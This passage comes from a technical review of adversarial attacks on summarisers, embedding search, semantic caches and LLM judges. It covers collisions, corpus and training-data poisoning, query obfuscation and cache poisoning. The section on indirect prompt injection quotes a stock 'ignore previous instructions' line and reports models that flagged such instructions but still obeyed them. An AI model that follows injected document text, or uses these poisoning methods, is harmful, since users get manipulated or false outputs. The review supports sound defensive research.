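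| Model | No edit | Letter deleted | Synonym | Look-alikes | First document moved to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 12.6 | 82.6 | 63.8 | 83.7 | 89.1 |
| T5 | 17.4 | 79.5 | 56.5 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Pegasus | 17.3 | 75.6 | 61.4 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 63.4 | 78.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 35.3 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 88.1 |

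The first three are specialised summarisers, and a single typing error often made them omit a sentence. The chatbots handled typing errors and synonyms but not look-alike characters. In one example, a story said that residents of the Russian city of Samara had been asked to shower in pairs to save water during the football World Cup. When a letter in "save" was replaced with a look-alike, the summary left out the showers and began with the water authorities. A person would probably not notice the edit, but it turned "save" into a string unfamiliar to the model.

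Of these four edits, moving the first document to the end had the largest effect on every model. This is good evidence of lead bias, though an attacker who writes one article can't usually choose its place in the group. The figures for look-alikes may be too high, because if a chatbot restored the normal letters, the check may have failed to recognise the sentence and counted it as missing. These chatbots are also several generations old.

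### Changing the facts with one word

Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, changed words to make the summary wrong. Their program, SummAttacker, finds the word to which BART paid most attention while writing its summary, leaving out names of people and places. A language model suggests ten replacements $w$ for this word $w_i$, and the program picks the one that maximises

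$$\cos\big(e_w-e_{w_i},\;-\nabla_{e_{w_i}}\log P(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct summary of the article $x$. This is close to HotFlip's estimate, but it uses only the direction of the change in the embedding and ignores the size.

The program changed "government" to "party" in a sentence about Barack Obama asking voters to support his government's economic policies. BART then wrote that Obama urged voters to back the policies of the "gop", the rival Republican party. Chen and colleagues found that "party" occurs together with "gop" six times as often as "government" does, which may explain the mistake. Across 50 summaries that got worse, the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals.

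Changing one word per text in Gigaword, a dataset of short news items, lowered one summariser's ROUGE-1 score by 4 points. On CNN/DailyMail, changing 5% of the tokens lowered another summariser's average ROUGE score by 7.3 points. Three doctoral students rated the edited texts only slightly lower for meaning than the originals (4.0 to 4.1 out of 5, against 4.4). But some replacements change the meaning. SummAttacker replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire", and a summary that then mentions a bonfire is faithful to the edited article, so some of the drop in ROUGE does not come from summariser errors.

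Retraining BART on edited articles, with some added variation inside the network, raised its ROUGE-1 score on attacked CNN/DailyMail articles from 36.5 to 42.2.

### Getting a good score without a summary

These studies rely on ROUGE to tell good summaries from bad ones, and PreSumm's training labels also come from it. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that scores well on such measures without writing summaries. A network predicts which of an article's words will appear in the reference summary. A simple program then copies the longest runs of those words, which produces fragments such as "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The".

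A single full stop fooled BERTScore, which compares embeddings. It averaged about 89.2 out of 100 against ordinary sentences, while the best of six real summarisers scored 88.9 on CNN/DailyMail. Mu and Lim also used trial and error to build a long string of punctuation and symbols that scored well against almost any sentence. They put this string in front of the fragments to fool both kinds of measure at once. The string was over 512 tokens long, so BERTScore did not process the fragments after it, and ROUGE ignored the symbols.

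The combined output scored 48.2 on ROUGE-1, above the best summariser's 46.7, and came second on METEOR, which also counts synonyms as matches. It scored lower on ROUGE-2, with 19.8 against 22.2. A check for long runs of symbols would catch this trick, as Mu and Lim point out, but detecting broken sentences would require a grammar check.

Song and colleagues' collisions had average BERTScores between −0.36 and −0.25, compared with 0.38 for the publishers' own summaries. Nonsense lowered the score in their tests, but Mu and Lim found nonsense that scored highly, so BERTScore isn't a reliable measure of whether such text is unrelated to an article, and the published examples are better evidence.

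### Poisoning a summariser, and repairing it

Unlike all these attacks, which change a summariser's input, data poisoning adds bad examples to its training data. Thota and Nilizadeh trained BART, T5 and Pegasus on 2,000 examples and estimated how strongly each example influenced the model's output. They then replaced the summaries in the most influential examples with versions that reversed the sentiment or added abusive remarks.

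With 30% of the training data poisoned, all three models often wrote summaries that reversed the source's meaning. When summarising a story about the theft of rare books in London, one poisoned model wrote that thieves "have not stolen" them. Poisoned examples chosen using one model also worked on others. When poisoned examples selected using BART made up 20% of the training data, T5 reversed the meaning in 80% of its summaries.

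The models also began to copy sentences from the documents instead of writing their own, starting at 7.5% poisoned data for BART and 10% for the other two. Thota and Nilizadeh measured copying by the cosine similarity between each summary sentence and the closest sentence in the documents. Embeddings often place a sentence close to its negation, so the measure probably counts "have not stolen" as almost a copy of "have stolen". Some of the apparent copies may therefore be sentences whose meaning the models reversed.

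In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), Thota and Nilizadeh tried to repair poisoned models. Their method first takes the 20% of training examples with the most influence and checks them for reversed sentiment, abuse, factual errors and bias. It then trains the model in reverse on the examples that fail. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make an example's summary more probable, and this "unlearning" makes it less probable:

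$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_{i\in\text{flagged}}\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ for the step size and $L_i$ for the model's error on example $i$. The process stops after 50 steps, or earlier if the model's summaries of clean documents get noticeably worse.

With 10% of the data poisoned, unlearning removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases, averaged over nine models, and ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.4 points out of 100. Copying scores, which had risen to between 0.77 and 0.90, returned nearly to normal. Deleting the bad examples and retraining from scratch removed the behaviour in 100% of cases. For small models, unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, so the time saved hardly justifies the worse result. Unlearning is more useful for large models, where it took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours, although calculating influence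 first took about three hours.

A buyer of a finished model may not have its training data. For this case, Thota and Nilizadeh returned to the edits from their earlier study, since poisoned models drop edited opening sentences even more readily than clean ones. If $E$ is the share of opening sentences missing from summaries, the test measures

$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{E_{\text{edited}}-E_{\text{unedited}}}{E_{\text{unedited}}}$$

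Clean models averaged 3.0 and poisoned ones between 8.2 and 10.9, so a threshold of 7.5 separated them perfectly.

But $E_{\text{edited}}$ can't exceed 1, so a model can only reach a sensitivity of 7.5 if $E_{\text{unedited}}$ is below $1/8.5$, or about 11.8%. In the 2024 study, unpoisoned BART already omitted 12.6% of unedited opening sentences, which would limit its sensitivity to 6.9 even if it omitted every edited one. T5 and Pegasus omitted more. A poisoned model that often omits unedited opening sentences would therefore pass the test.

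### Inserted instructions

An attacker can also insert an instruction, such as a line telling any AI system to ignore its previous instructions and output random numbers. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It works differently from a semantic collision, which succeeds by scoring higher than other sentences. PreSumm can't follow instructions, so it would score the line like any other sentence and at worst copy it into the summary. A language model, however, receives its user's request and the document as one stream of text and may treat a line in the document as a request.

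Song and colleagues needed the model's weights and a separate search for each article, whereas anyone can write an instruction in plain English and try it on every model. A filter for gibberish won't stop an instruction like that.

People already hide instructions in documents. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports hidden instructions in CVs, almost all telling the model to recommend the candidate, and one in a thesis that was apparently meant to disrupt automatic summaries. For *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) built 282 web pages and hid instructions in half of them. Many of these instructions measurably changed the meaning or style of language models' summaries.

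Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how well injected instructions from real web pages work. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. Most of the instructions were invisible to human visitors. The researchers then kept 100 different instructions on their original pages and asked 13 language models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 attempts.

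The models obeyed the instruction in 81 attempts, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when they received only the page's plain text, because plain text does not show which lines were invisible on the original page. With the page's full code, the rate was 1.1%, partly because some models produced no summary when the input was too long. On plain text, small models obeyed 8% of the time. The two commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 attempts across all formats.

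These rates are far below those for collisions, but Song and colleagues optimised each collision against the model they were attacking, whereas website owners wrote these instructions for unknown systems, and many used the same few templates. Khodayari and colleagues also counted an attempt as successful only if the model followed the instruction instead of summarising, so a slanted summary would not count.

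The commercial models pointed out the instruction in a quarter of their attempts. In six cases, a model warned about the instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German.

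## Are the similarity models in use in 2026 open to the same manipulation?

The embedding models of 2026 are still vulnerable, but most attacks work well only if the attacker has the same model or a close relative of it. A collision in a news article competes with a few dozen sentences for a place in the summary, whereas one aimed at a search engine may have to outrank millions of documents. Song and colleagues attacked search successfully on a small scale in 2020, and later researchers have done so with large collections and newer models.

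### Moving irrelevant articles up the rankings

Song and colleagues attacked Birch, a search engine that works in two stages. First, a standard keyword formula called BM25 picks 1,000 articles. BERT then scores each sentence $x_i$ in an article against the query $q$, and Birch combines the two results:

$$\text{score}=\gamma\,S_{\text{BM25}}+(1-\gamma)\sum_i\kappa_i\,S(q,x_i)$$

Here $\gamma$ and the $\kappa_i$ are fixed weights. Because the sentence scores are added up, one very high score can raise the rank of an otherwise irrelevant article. For each of 50 query topics, Song and colleagues inserted collisions into irrelevant newspaper articles that Birch had ranked between 900th and 1,000th.

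| Text | Average score | Article reached top 10 (%) | Article reached top 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring real sentences | 1.34 | – | – |
| HotFlip baseline | −0.96 | 0.0 | 16.5 |
| Aggressive collision | 1.62 | 49.9 | 86.7 |
| Regularised collision | 0.86 | 20.6 | 69.7 |
| Natural collision | 0.77 | 12.3 | 60.6 |

HotFlip's strings never got an article into the top ten, so inserting an odd string alone wasn't enough. Song and colleagues suggest that fluent collisions are harder to find for this task because its topics are short phrases with narrow meanings.

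The keyword stage limited the attack because the collisions contained none of the query's words, so they did not help an article reach BM25's top 1,000. The attacker also had to know each query in advance and create a new collision for it.

### One passage for many queries

Many newer search engines also use an embedding model for the first stage, comparing the query with every passage in the collection. An attacker can try to write a passage that ranks highly for queries they have never seen. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) called this corpus poisoning in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. The attack adds text to the collection without changing the model's weights.

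They sorted sample questions into groups with similar embeddings. For each group, they used HotFlip to build one passage with a high average similarity to the group's questions. They then added these passages to a collection of 2.6 million real ones and asked new questions. The table gives the percentage of new questions for which at least one crafted passage appeared in the top 20 results.

| Model | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
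|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever with further training | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on one dataset | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| ColBERT (late interaction) | 0.1 | 8.5 | 20.1 |

The crafted passages were 50 tokens long, except those for ColBERT, which needed 250 tokens to reach these rates. With 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the collection, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for each of the first five models.

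The passages for Contriever also worked on subjects they were not built for. Fifty passages built from general-knowledge questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of finance questions and 97.2% of Quora questions. When each passage had to begin with a fixed conspiracy slogan, ten passages still reached the top 20 for 59.6% of general-knowledge questions.

However, *GASLITEing the Retrieval* compares nine popular embedding models and reports that Contriever is unusually easy to attack. It also tests more realistic goals. An attacker who knows the exact query can consistently get a passage to the top of the results. To reach everyone asking about one subject, such as Harry Potter, an attacker can add as few as ten passages to a collection of ten million (0.0001%) and appear in the top results for most of those queries. Reaching queries on all subjects at once takes many more passages.

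In one example from that paper, the attacker's message is "Voldemort was right all along!" and the optimised text after it begins "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy". The added text is gibberish, but it uses words related to Harry Potter. Song and colleagues would have excluded some of these words as too closely related to the query, but someone promoting a message has no reason to avoid them.

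Keyword search withstood the attack. When Zhong and colleagues optimised passages against BM25, they got strings such as "what" repeated 50 times, and none reached the top 20 for any question. Keyword search still isn't safe in general, because stuffing a page with the right keywords is one of the oldest ways to manipulate a search engine.

### Inserting ordinary text

Some attacks need no optimisation. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested embedding models and rerankers with two simple edits, inserting the query into an unrelated passage and inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage. They added each edited passage to a collection of more than eight million and recorded its rank for the query. For the rerankers, they recorded its rank among 100 passages chosen by BM25.

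An unrelated passage with the query placed once at the start ranked first at most 6.8% of the time with any of the five embedding models. When the query appeared three times, the passage ranked first between 12% and 20% of the time. When the rest of the passage was a random list of words, the rate was between 23% and 48%. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query has more influence on the passage's embedding when the text around it isn't coherent.

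For the second edit, they added a random sentence to the end of the model's top-ranked passage. The edited passage ranked in the top five between 54% and 84% of the time for the embedding models and at least 88% of the time for the four rerankers. It ranked first up to 23% of the time, even though the unedited passage was still in the collection. Larger models were not consistently safer. BGE-large ranked the edited passage first 10.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for BGE-base.

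After the second edit, most of the passage still answers the query and arguably deserves a high rank, so the edit is not a semantic collision. But it suits an advertiser or propagandist just as well, since people who read the answer will also see the inserted sentence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) groups search models with reward models, because both fail in the same way when they give a worse text a higher score.

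### Replacing the query with noise

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026), in *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, changed the query rather than the documents. They searched for a meaningless string whose embedding $Q^*$ was as close as possible to the embedding $Q$ of a real query, then checked whether the string and the real query returned the same result.

Each string is 64 symbols separated by spaces, where a symbol is a letter, a digit, a punctuation mark, or a pair of letters or digits. The string starts as 64 colons. At each step, the program replaces one symbol at random and keeps the change only if the cosine similarity $Q\cdot Q^*$ goes up (both embeddings have length 1). It tries 50,000 changes and rejects any string that contains a word of three or more letters from the query. The program doesn't use gradients, the documents or their rankings, but it has to run the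 embedding model on every new string.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which the string returned the same top result as the real query. Intent routing means deciding which of a fixed list of requests a user is making. In the tool task, an AI agent looks up the right software function, and in the memory task it looks up an earlier conversation. SciFact is a search for scientific papers relevant to a claim, and NFCorpus is a search of medical documents. The last column gives the range across the three models for random strings of the same kinds of symbols.

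| Task | BGE-base | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Jina v5 Nano | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent routing (CLINC150) | 89.1 | 82.7 | 90.1 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Choosing a tool (BFCL) | 70.5 | 82.4 | 74.6 | 0.0–1.2 |
| Agent memory (LongMemEval) | 62.2 | 37.7 | 62.7 | 0.0–2.6 |
| SciFact | 53.0 | 60.3 | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| NFCorpus | 30.3 | 39.6 | 44.4 | – |

The random strings almost never returned the right result, so the models don't simply treat all gibberish alike.

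The low rates on NFCorpus somewhat understate how much of the query's meaning the strings carried. With BGE-base, the string returned the same top document as the query 30.3% of the time, but its top document was relevant 35.5% of the time. In at least 5% of cases, it therefore found a relevant document other than the query's top result. For the real queries, the top document was relevant only 48.3% of the time.

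The meaningless-looking strings may contain traces of the query. For "Is Milk and Mucus a Myth?", the string included the fragments "mu lk", and it returned the same top document as the question, an article about whether milk increases mucus production. The ban on copying applies only to whole words, so the program can still use pieces of them. When Gupta and colleagues allowed only single characters, BGE-base's rate on intent routing fell from 89.1% to 42.8%. With three-character symbols, it rose to 95.2%. This fits the idea that word fragments carry meaning, but longer symbols also give the program far more options, so either could explain the results.

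The order of the symbols matters too. Shuffling a finished string reduced BGE-base's rate to 22.5% on intent routing and 6.2% on SciFact. Both rates are still well above those for random strings, so part of the effect comes from which symbols are present, regardless of order.

Gupta and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. If $c$ is the cosine similarity between the query and the string, then for any document embedding $A$ of length 1,

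$$|Q\cdot A-Q^*\cdot A|\;\le\;\lVert Q-Q^*\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

So no document's score can change by more than $\sqrt{2-2c}$, where $c$ is the similarity between the request and its string, and the top document must stay on top if it leads by more than twice this limit. At $c=0.99$, the required lead is about 0.28. On intent routing with BGE-base, the average $c$ was 0.852, which would require a lead of about 1.09, and real leads are much smaller. In one example, a request to book a flight and its string had a similarity of 0.952, so scores could have changed by up to 0.31. The right tool led by only 0.025, but its score changed by 0.013 and it stayed on top.

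The guarantee therefore can't explain most of the successes. More likely, the remaining difference between the two embeddings points in a direction unrelated to any particular document. BGE-base's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and a difference of length 0.31 in a random direction would typically change a score by about $0.31/\sqrt{768}\approx0.011$, which is close to the change in the flight example.

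Newer and larger models were no safer. Gupta and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and the rate on SciFact rose from 60.3% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 67.7% for the one with 8 billion. Rates for other models varied widely, including 27.7% for GTE-large and 41.0% for E5-large-v2. For intent routing, the search took only about 5 to 15 seconds per query on a data-centre processor. It also did better than a version guided by HotFlip's gradients, which scored 34.0% on SciFact with BGE-base.

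The attack was much weaker against the late-interaction model ColBERTv2, even though the strings were optimised for it. On SciFact, only 11.3% of them returned the same top result. The figure was 2.7% when a cross-encoder reranked BGE-base's first 100 results, but the program had optimised those strings only for BGE-base. Song and colleagues fooled cross-encoders by optimising directly against them, so the result doesn't show that cross-encoders are safe from an attacker who targets them.

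### Making a cache return the wrong answer

Running a large language model is expensive, so some services store its answers and reuse them. A semantic cache embeds each new query and compares the embedding with those of earlier queries. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the service returns the stored answer instead of running the model. This is like merging duplicate questions on Quora, except that a program now gives the user the stored answer directly.

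In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked caches that several users share. The attacker submits a crafted prompt, and the service stores its answer. If another user's unrelated question then matches that prompt, that user gets the stored answer. They argue that any cache designed to recognise reworded questions is open to such false matches.

They assumed black-box access, meaning the attacker could send prompts and see the responses but didn't know the cache's embedding model, similarity threshold or contents. He optimised his prompts on a public embedding model as a stand-in. The victims' questions were 50 ordinary ones from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, and the threshold was 0.8. The table shows how often a question returned the planted answer, in per cent.

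| Method | GPTCache | AWS Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 36.2 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| Full attack | 86.9 | 80.6 | 88.3 |
| Full attack, with most testing on the stand-in | 83.1 | 78.2 | 86.7 |

GPTCache is open-source software, and the other two are commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft. The genetic algorithm is a simpler search that combines and mutates candidate texts.

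With only 50 questions, the differences between the three services mean little. If each question were a single independent trial, a rate of 87% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The contrast with the genetic algorithm is far too large to be due to chance.

The attack works only if the attacker predicts the victim's question and the victim asks it while the planted answer is still in the cache. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any ban on using words from the victim's question in the crafted prompt. Some of the similarity may therefore come from relevant words, as in the Harry Potter example, although the stored answer was unrelated to the user's question.

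A wrong answer matters more when an AI agent acts on it. In a second test, the cache stored an agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software), and 90.6% of requests matched the planted entry. The attack cut the agent's accuracy in choosing the right tool from 93.2% to 8.7%.

### Do collisions work on other models?

An attacker who doesn't have the target model can craft a text using another model and hope that it also fools the target. In some tests this never works, and in others it works in most cases.

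| Study | Crafted on | Tried on | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | BERT paraphrase detector | BERT, trained with a different random seed | 38.9–64.5 |
| Song and colleagues | BERT paraphrase detector | RoBERTa | 0 |
| Song and colleagues | Bi-encoder for replies | Poly-encoder | 60.5–77.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever | Contriever with further training | under 0.5 |
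| Zhong and colleagues | One family of search models | Another family | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four small embedding models | One another | 49.8–86.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Three embedding models | One another | 0.0–18.7 |

The ranges for Song and colleagues cover their three kinds of collision. The bi-encoder and poly-encoder came from the same pre-trained network, as did the two versions of BERT, but RoBERTa was pre-trained separately. The table doesn't show a trend from no transfer between different models in 2020 to frequent transfer in 2026, because the two 2026 studies disagree with each other.

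A cache entry has to pass one threshold for one question, whereas Zhong and colleagues' passages had to reach the top 20 among 2.6 million for questions the attacker had never seen. A small loss of similarity on a new model could therefore push the passages out of the results, which may be why they failed even on a close relative of Contriever.

The attacks also used different kinds of text. Relevant words are relevant to any competent model, so a text that contains them should transfer better than one that exploits the quirks of a single network. Song and colleagues excluded the input's own words, and Gupta and colleagues used only short symbols. Zhang and colleagues' method had neither restriction and favoured fluent text.

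The models in the cache study were more alike as well. All four split text with BERT's vocabulary, so each received a crafted prompt as the same list of tokens. BERT and RoBERTa split text differently from each other, as do the three models that Gupta and colleagues used. Even within the cache study, attacks transferred more often between similar models. Prompts crafted on BGE succeeded on E5 86.9% of the time but on MiniLM only 50.7%. The GPTCache attack also relied on transfer, since the attacker used BGE as a stand-in for the cache's model, E5.

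Other researchers also disagree about transfer. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) generates readable documents that fool search models and reports that these documents transfer poorly between embedding models. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) describes its documents, which are mostly nonsensical, as transferable.

Poor transfer protects a service only if its embedding model is secret, and many services use public ones. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* reports that people had downloaded one version of MiniLM more than 300 million times by February 2025. An attacker could also prepare a text for each popular model and try them all. Gupta and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

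### Asking a language model to judge

Tamber and Lin also asked two language models, GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, to rate how relevant a passage was to a query on a scale from 0 to 3. Inserting the query or its keywords into unrelated text, which worked well on embedding models, almost never fooled GPT-4o, which gave at most 0.2% of such passages a perfect score. Llama gave at most 0.8% a perfect score, although it rated 22.3% of random word lists at 2 or higher when the query's keywords came at the end. GPT-4 may have been easier to fool, since Alaofi and colleagues found in 2024 that it sometimes rated passages as relevant that merely contained the query's words.

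When relevant passages contained unrelated sentences, GPT-4o gave a perfect score to between 31% and 56% of them, depending on the number and position of the unrelated sentences, and rated more than 94% at 2 or higher. A rating of 2 is easy to defend because the passage still answers the query, but a perfect score is harder to justify. The perfect scores also followed no sensible pattern. GPT-4o gave more of them when the unrelated sentence came first (53.2%) than when it came last (30.6%), and adding a second unrelated sentence at the start raised the rate slightly, to 55.7%.

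The rate reached 100% when the relevant part was a 200-word passage that GPT-4o had written. One stray sentence makes up a smaller share of a longer passage, but GPT-4o may also have favoured its own writing. Hateful sentences lowered the rate of perfect scores only to 41.4%, compared with 63.1% for random sentences of similar length.

Both models date from 2024, and their successors may be stricter. Tamber and Lin used only simple insertions, so their results don't show how a prompted language model would respond to text optimised against it. The closest evidence comes from Bukharin and colleagues, whose optimised replies may have fooled Llama 405B when it was used as a judge.

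## Why do models score unrelated texts as similar?

Collisions probably have more to do with gaps in training than with models learning to recognise surface similarity, such as shared words, instead of meaning. The training data determines how a model scores texts like those it contains but leaves the scores of almost all other strings unconstrained, and an attacker can search those strings for high scores. Surface similarity is the usual explanation, and it accounts for many failures on ordinary sentences but not for most collisions.

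### Shared words and related words

The PAWS results fit the surface explanation well, and so does an experiment on two-word phrases. Yu and Ettinger trained a classifier to decide from the embeddings of two phrases whether they were paraphrases. It was right more than 90% of the time on about 12,000 pairs in which the non-paraphrases were random combinations. On a second set, every pair, paraphrase or not, had exactly half its words in common. The classifier did barely better than guessing on this set, whichever of the five networks supplied the embeddings, so most of its accuracy on the first set had come from word overlap.

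Song and colleagues didn't allow collisions to contain the input's content words, so literal overlap can't explain why models score the two texts as similar. Some collisions do contain words related to the input's topic. But collisions that relied on such words should also fool other models, and none of the collisions crafted on a BERT paraphrase detector fooled RoBERTa.

Gupta and colleagues replaced real queries with strings of symbols and then shuffled those strings, which separates the effect of the symbols from the effect of their order. The table gives the average cosine similarity between real queries and three kinds of string in the intent-routing task.

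| Model | Random string | Optimised string, shuffled | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 0.502 | 0.676 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.600 | 0.690 | 0.914 |
| Jina v5 Nano | 0.110 | 0.422 | 0.778 |

After shuffling, about half of the gain over a random string remained for BGE-base and Jina, and less than a third remained for Qwen3. The rest of the gain depends on a particular order that means nothing to a reader.

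### Word order

Shuffling the words of a sentence often makes little difference to a paraphrase detector's output. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested detectors built on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. They took pairs that a detector had classified correctly, half of them paraphrases, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair. For example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?"

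A detector that rejected every shuffled sentence would score 50%, because it would be wrong about all the paraphrases and right about all the other pairs. The detectors scored 83.2% on QQP and 83.9% on MRPC. Even if they got every non-paraphrase right, they must have accepted at least 66.4% of the shuffled QQP duplicates, because the average of 66.4% and 100% is 83.2%. Their average confidence on QQP fell only from 0.98 to 0.96.

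A person could guess what the shuffled question about marijuana meant, so accepting it as a duplicate isn't clearly a mistake. The detectors are harder to defend when a sentence stays grammatical but changes meaning, as often happens when two nouns trade places. Pham and colleagues also swapped two random nouns in each sentence, and the detectors kept 86.9% of their answers on QQP and 96.5% on MRPC.

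The networks can learn to use word order if their training requires it. Pham and colleagues trained them to judge whether sentences were acceptable English, using data that included ungrammatical sentences. Shuffling the words then reduced their accuracy from 100% to 50.7%, and they classified nearly all shuffled sentences as unacceptable. Detectors trained on QQP or MRPC never had to learn to use word order, because people wrote all the sentences in those datasets for other people to read.

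Work from 2026 suggests that newer models are sensitive to word order but don't always depend on it. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compared how embeddings from Llama 2, an open language model, arrange a collection of texts relative to one another when the texts are normal, reversed or shuffled. On a scale where 1 means an identical arrangement, the reversed and shuffled versions scored between 0.67 and 0.71 against the normal texts. Changing the prompt instead of the word order gave scores above 0.90.

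*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much language models agree on which sentences are alike. Agreement was 0.47 when both models received the same sentences and 0.44 when one received paraphrases. It fell to 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences, about the same as for plain lists of words. But in the models' first layer, scrambled sentences produced almost as much agreement as intact ones, so the effect of word order develops in later layers.

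In older networks, the more a text is shuffled, the more its embedding changes. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) reports that fully shuffling a text left its BERT embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the original, compared with 0.89 when blocks of eight words stayed intact. RoBERTa's averaged embeddings changed less.

Some tasks hardly require word order. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave language models written reasoning for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and asked for the answers. The models still scored between 62% and 90% when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but under 3% when the words were replaced with random ones. The models may have needed to do little more than find the right number in the reasoning, so this result doesn't show that they would ignore word order in a paraphrase test.

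An attacker can therefore fool a model with suitable words that don't form a sentence. This explains why the aggressive collisions worked despite their bad grammar, but not why the words in them were suitable.

### Texts that training never covered

Similarity models learn from labelled pairs that normally contain only text people wrote. They have no labelled examples of how to score a string like "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad" against a question about cannabis oil, so the score they give it is a by-product of what they learned about real sentences.

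*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that many embedding models train on pairs of sentences, so even an ordinary word may be unlike their training data when it appears alone. Most of the models in that study produced their best word embeddings when the word was put into an instruction that began "Represent the semantic concept".

The similarity scores that a model gives to nonsense can vary widely between tasks. Gupta and colleagues found that the average similarity between Qwen3's embeddings of a real query and a random string was 0.60 for intent routing but 0.20 for scientific claims. A model that had learned to treat nonsense as unrelated to everything would presumably give similar scores in both cases.

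An attack can work even if very few unrelated texts score as similar to the input. Suppose that only one in a million random 20-token strings scores above 0.5 for some input. A test of a thousand random strings would almost certainly find none of these, but there are about $3.5\times10^{89}$ possible strings, so more than $10^{83}$ of them would be collisions. This fits the finding that ordinary unrelated text almost never succeeds while optimised text almost always does.

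The evidence on transfer also fits the idea that the scores models give nonsense are accidents of training. If they are, networks trained differently should have different accidents, as BERT and RoBERTa seem to, although the two models also split text differently, which may contribute. Many of the accidents probably date from pre-training, because collisions often transferred between two BERT detectors with the same pre-trained network.

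Natural collisions are harder to explain this way because they are close to real English. They worked as well as gibberish against the MRPC detector and somewhat worse against the QQP detector, possibly because MRPC has no completely unrelated pairs, so even a fluent sentence on a different subject is outside that detector's training. The comparison supports this only weakly, since the two detectors used different networks and the attacks on them used different settings.

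### Ignoring differences that matter

Song and colleagues link collisions to earlier work on images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied changes that leave a classifier's output the same. Some of this invariance is useful, since a photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the cat moves to the left. Invariance is excessive when the output stays the same even though the correct answer has changed:

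$$o(x)\neq o(x^*)\quad\text{but}\quad G(x)=G(x^*)$$

Here $x$ and $x^*$ are two inputs, $o$ is the label that a person would give and $G$ is the output of the network.

To produce such images, they built a network $F$ that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers, of which the first part, $z_s$, determines the class and the classifier ignores the rest, $z_n$. They took $z_s$ from one image and $z_n$ from another and ran the network in reverse:

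$$x_{\text{new}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\tilde z_n)$$

The new image looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first image for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate was 29.5%, within the range of 24.7% to 30.4% for three standard networks. A gradient-based search produced the same kind of failure in an ordinary network.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the right label but not for using all the evidence. Once a few features predict the label well, the network gains little by learning others. In one experiment, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a large one with perfect accuracy, yet the researchers could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the network's answer. A second network that used only the numbers the first one ignored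 did not have this weakness, so the data contained enough information to avoid it.

The same reasoning would apply to text. If shared or related words predict the label for most training pairs, a detector gains little from checking whether a sentence makes sense. The surface-similarity explanation is then a special case of excessive invariance, in which the model ignores differences in word order and sentence structure.

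In a bi-encoder, the comparison of embeddings can also hide a difference that the network has registered. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) finds that cosine similarity captures only shallow differences between sentence embeddings, because it treats all dimensions alike. Linguistic information is in weighted combinations of dimensions instead. For a simple example, take an embedding with 768 entries of equal size and suppose that eight of them record who did what to whom. Reversing the sign of all eight gives

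$$\cos=\frac{760-8}{768}\approx0.98$$

A classifier using those eight entries could detect their complete reversal, even though the cosine hardly changes. This may be why Deng's probes separated paraphrases from word-swapped sentences much better than embedding comparisons did.

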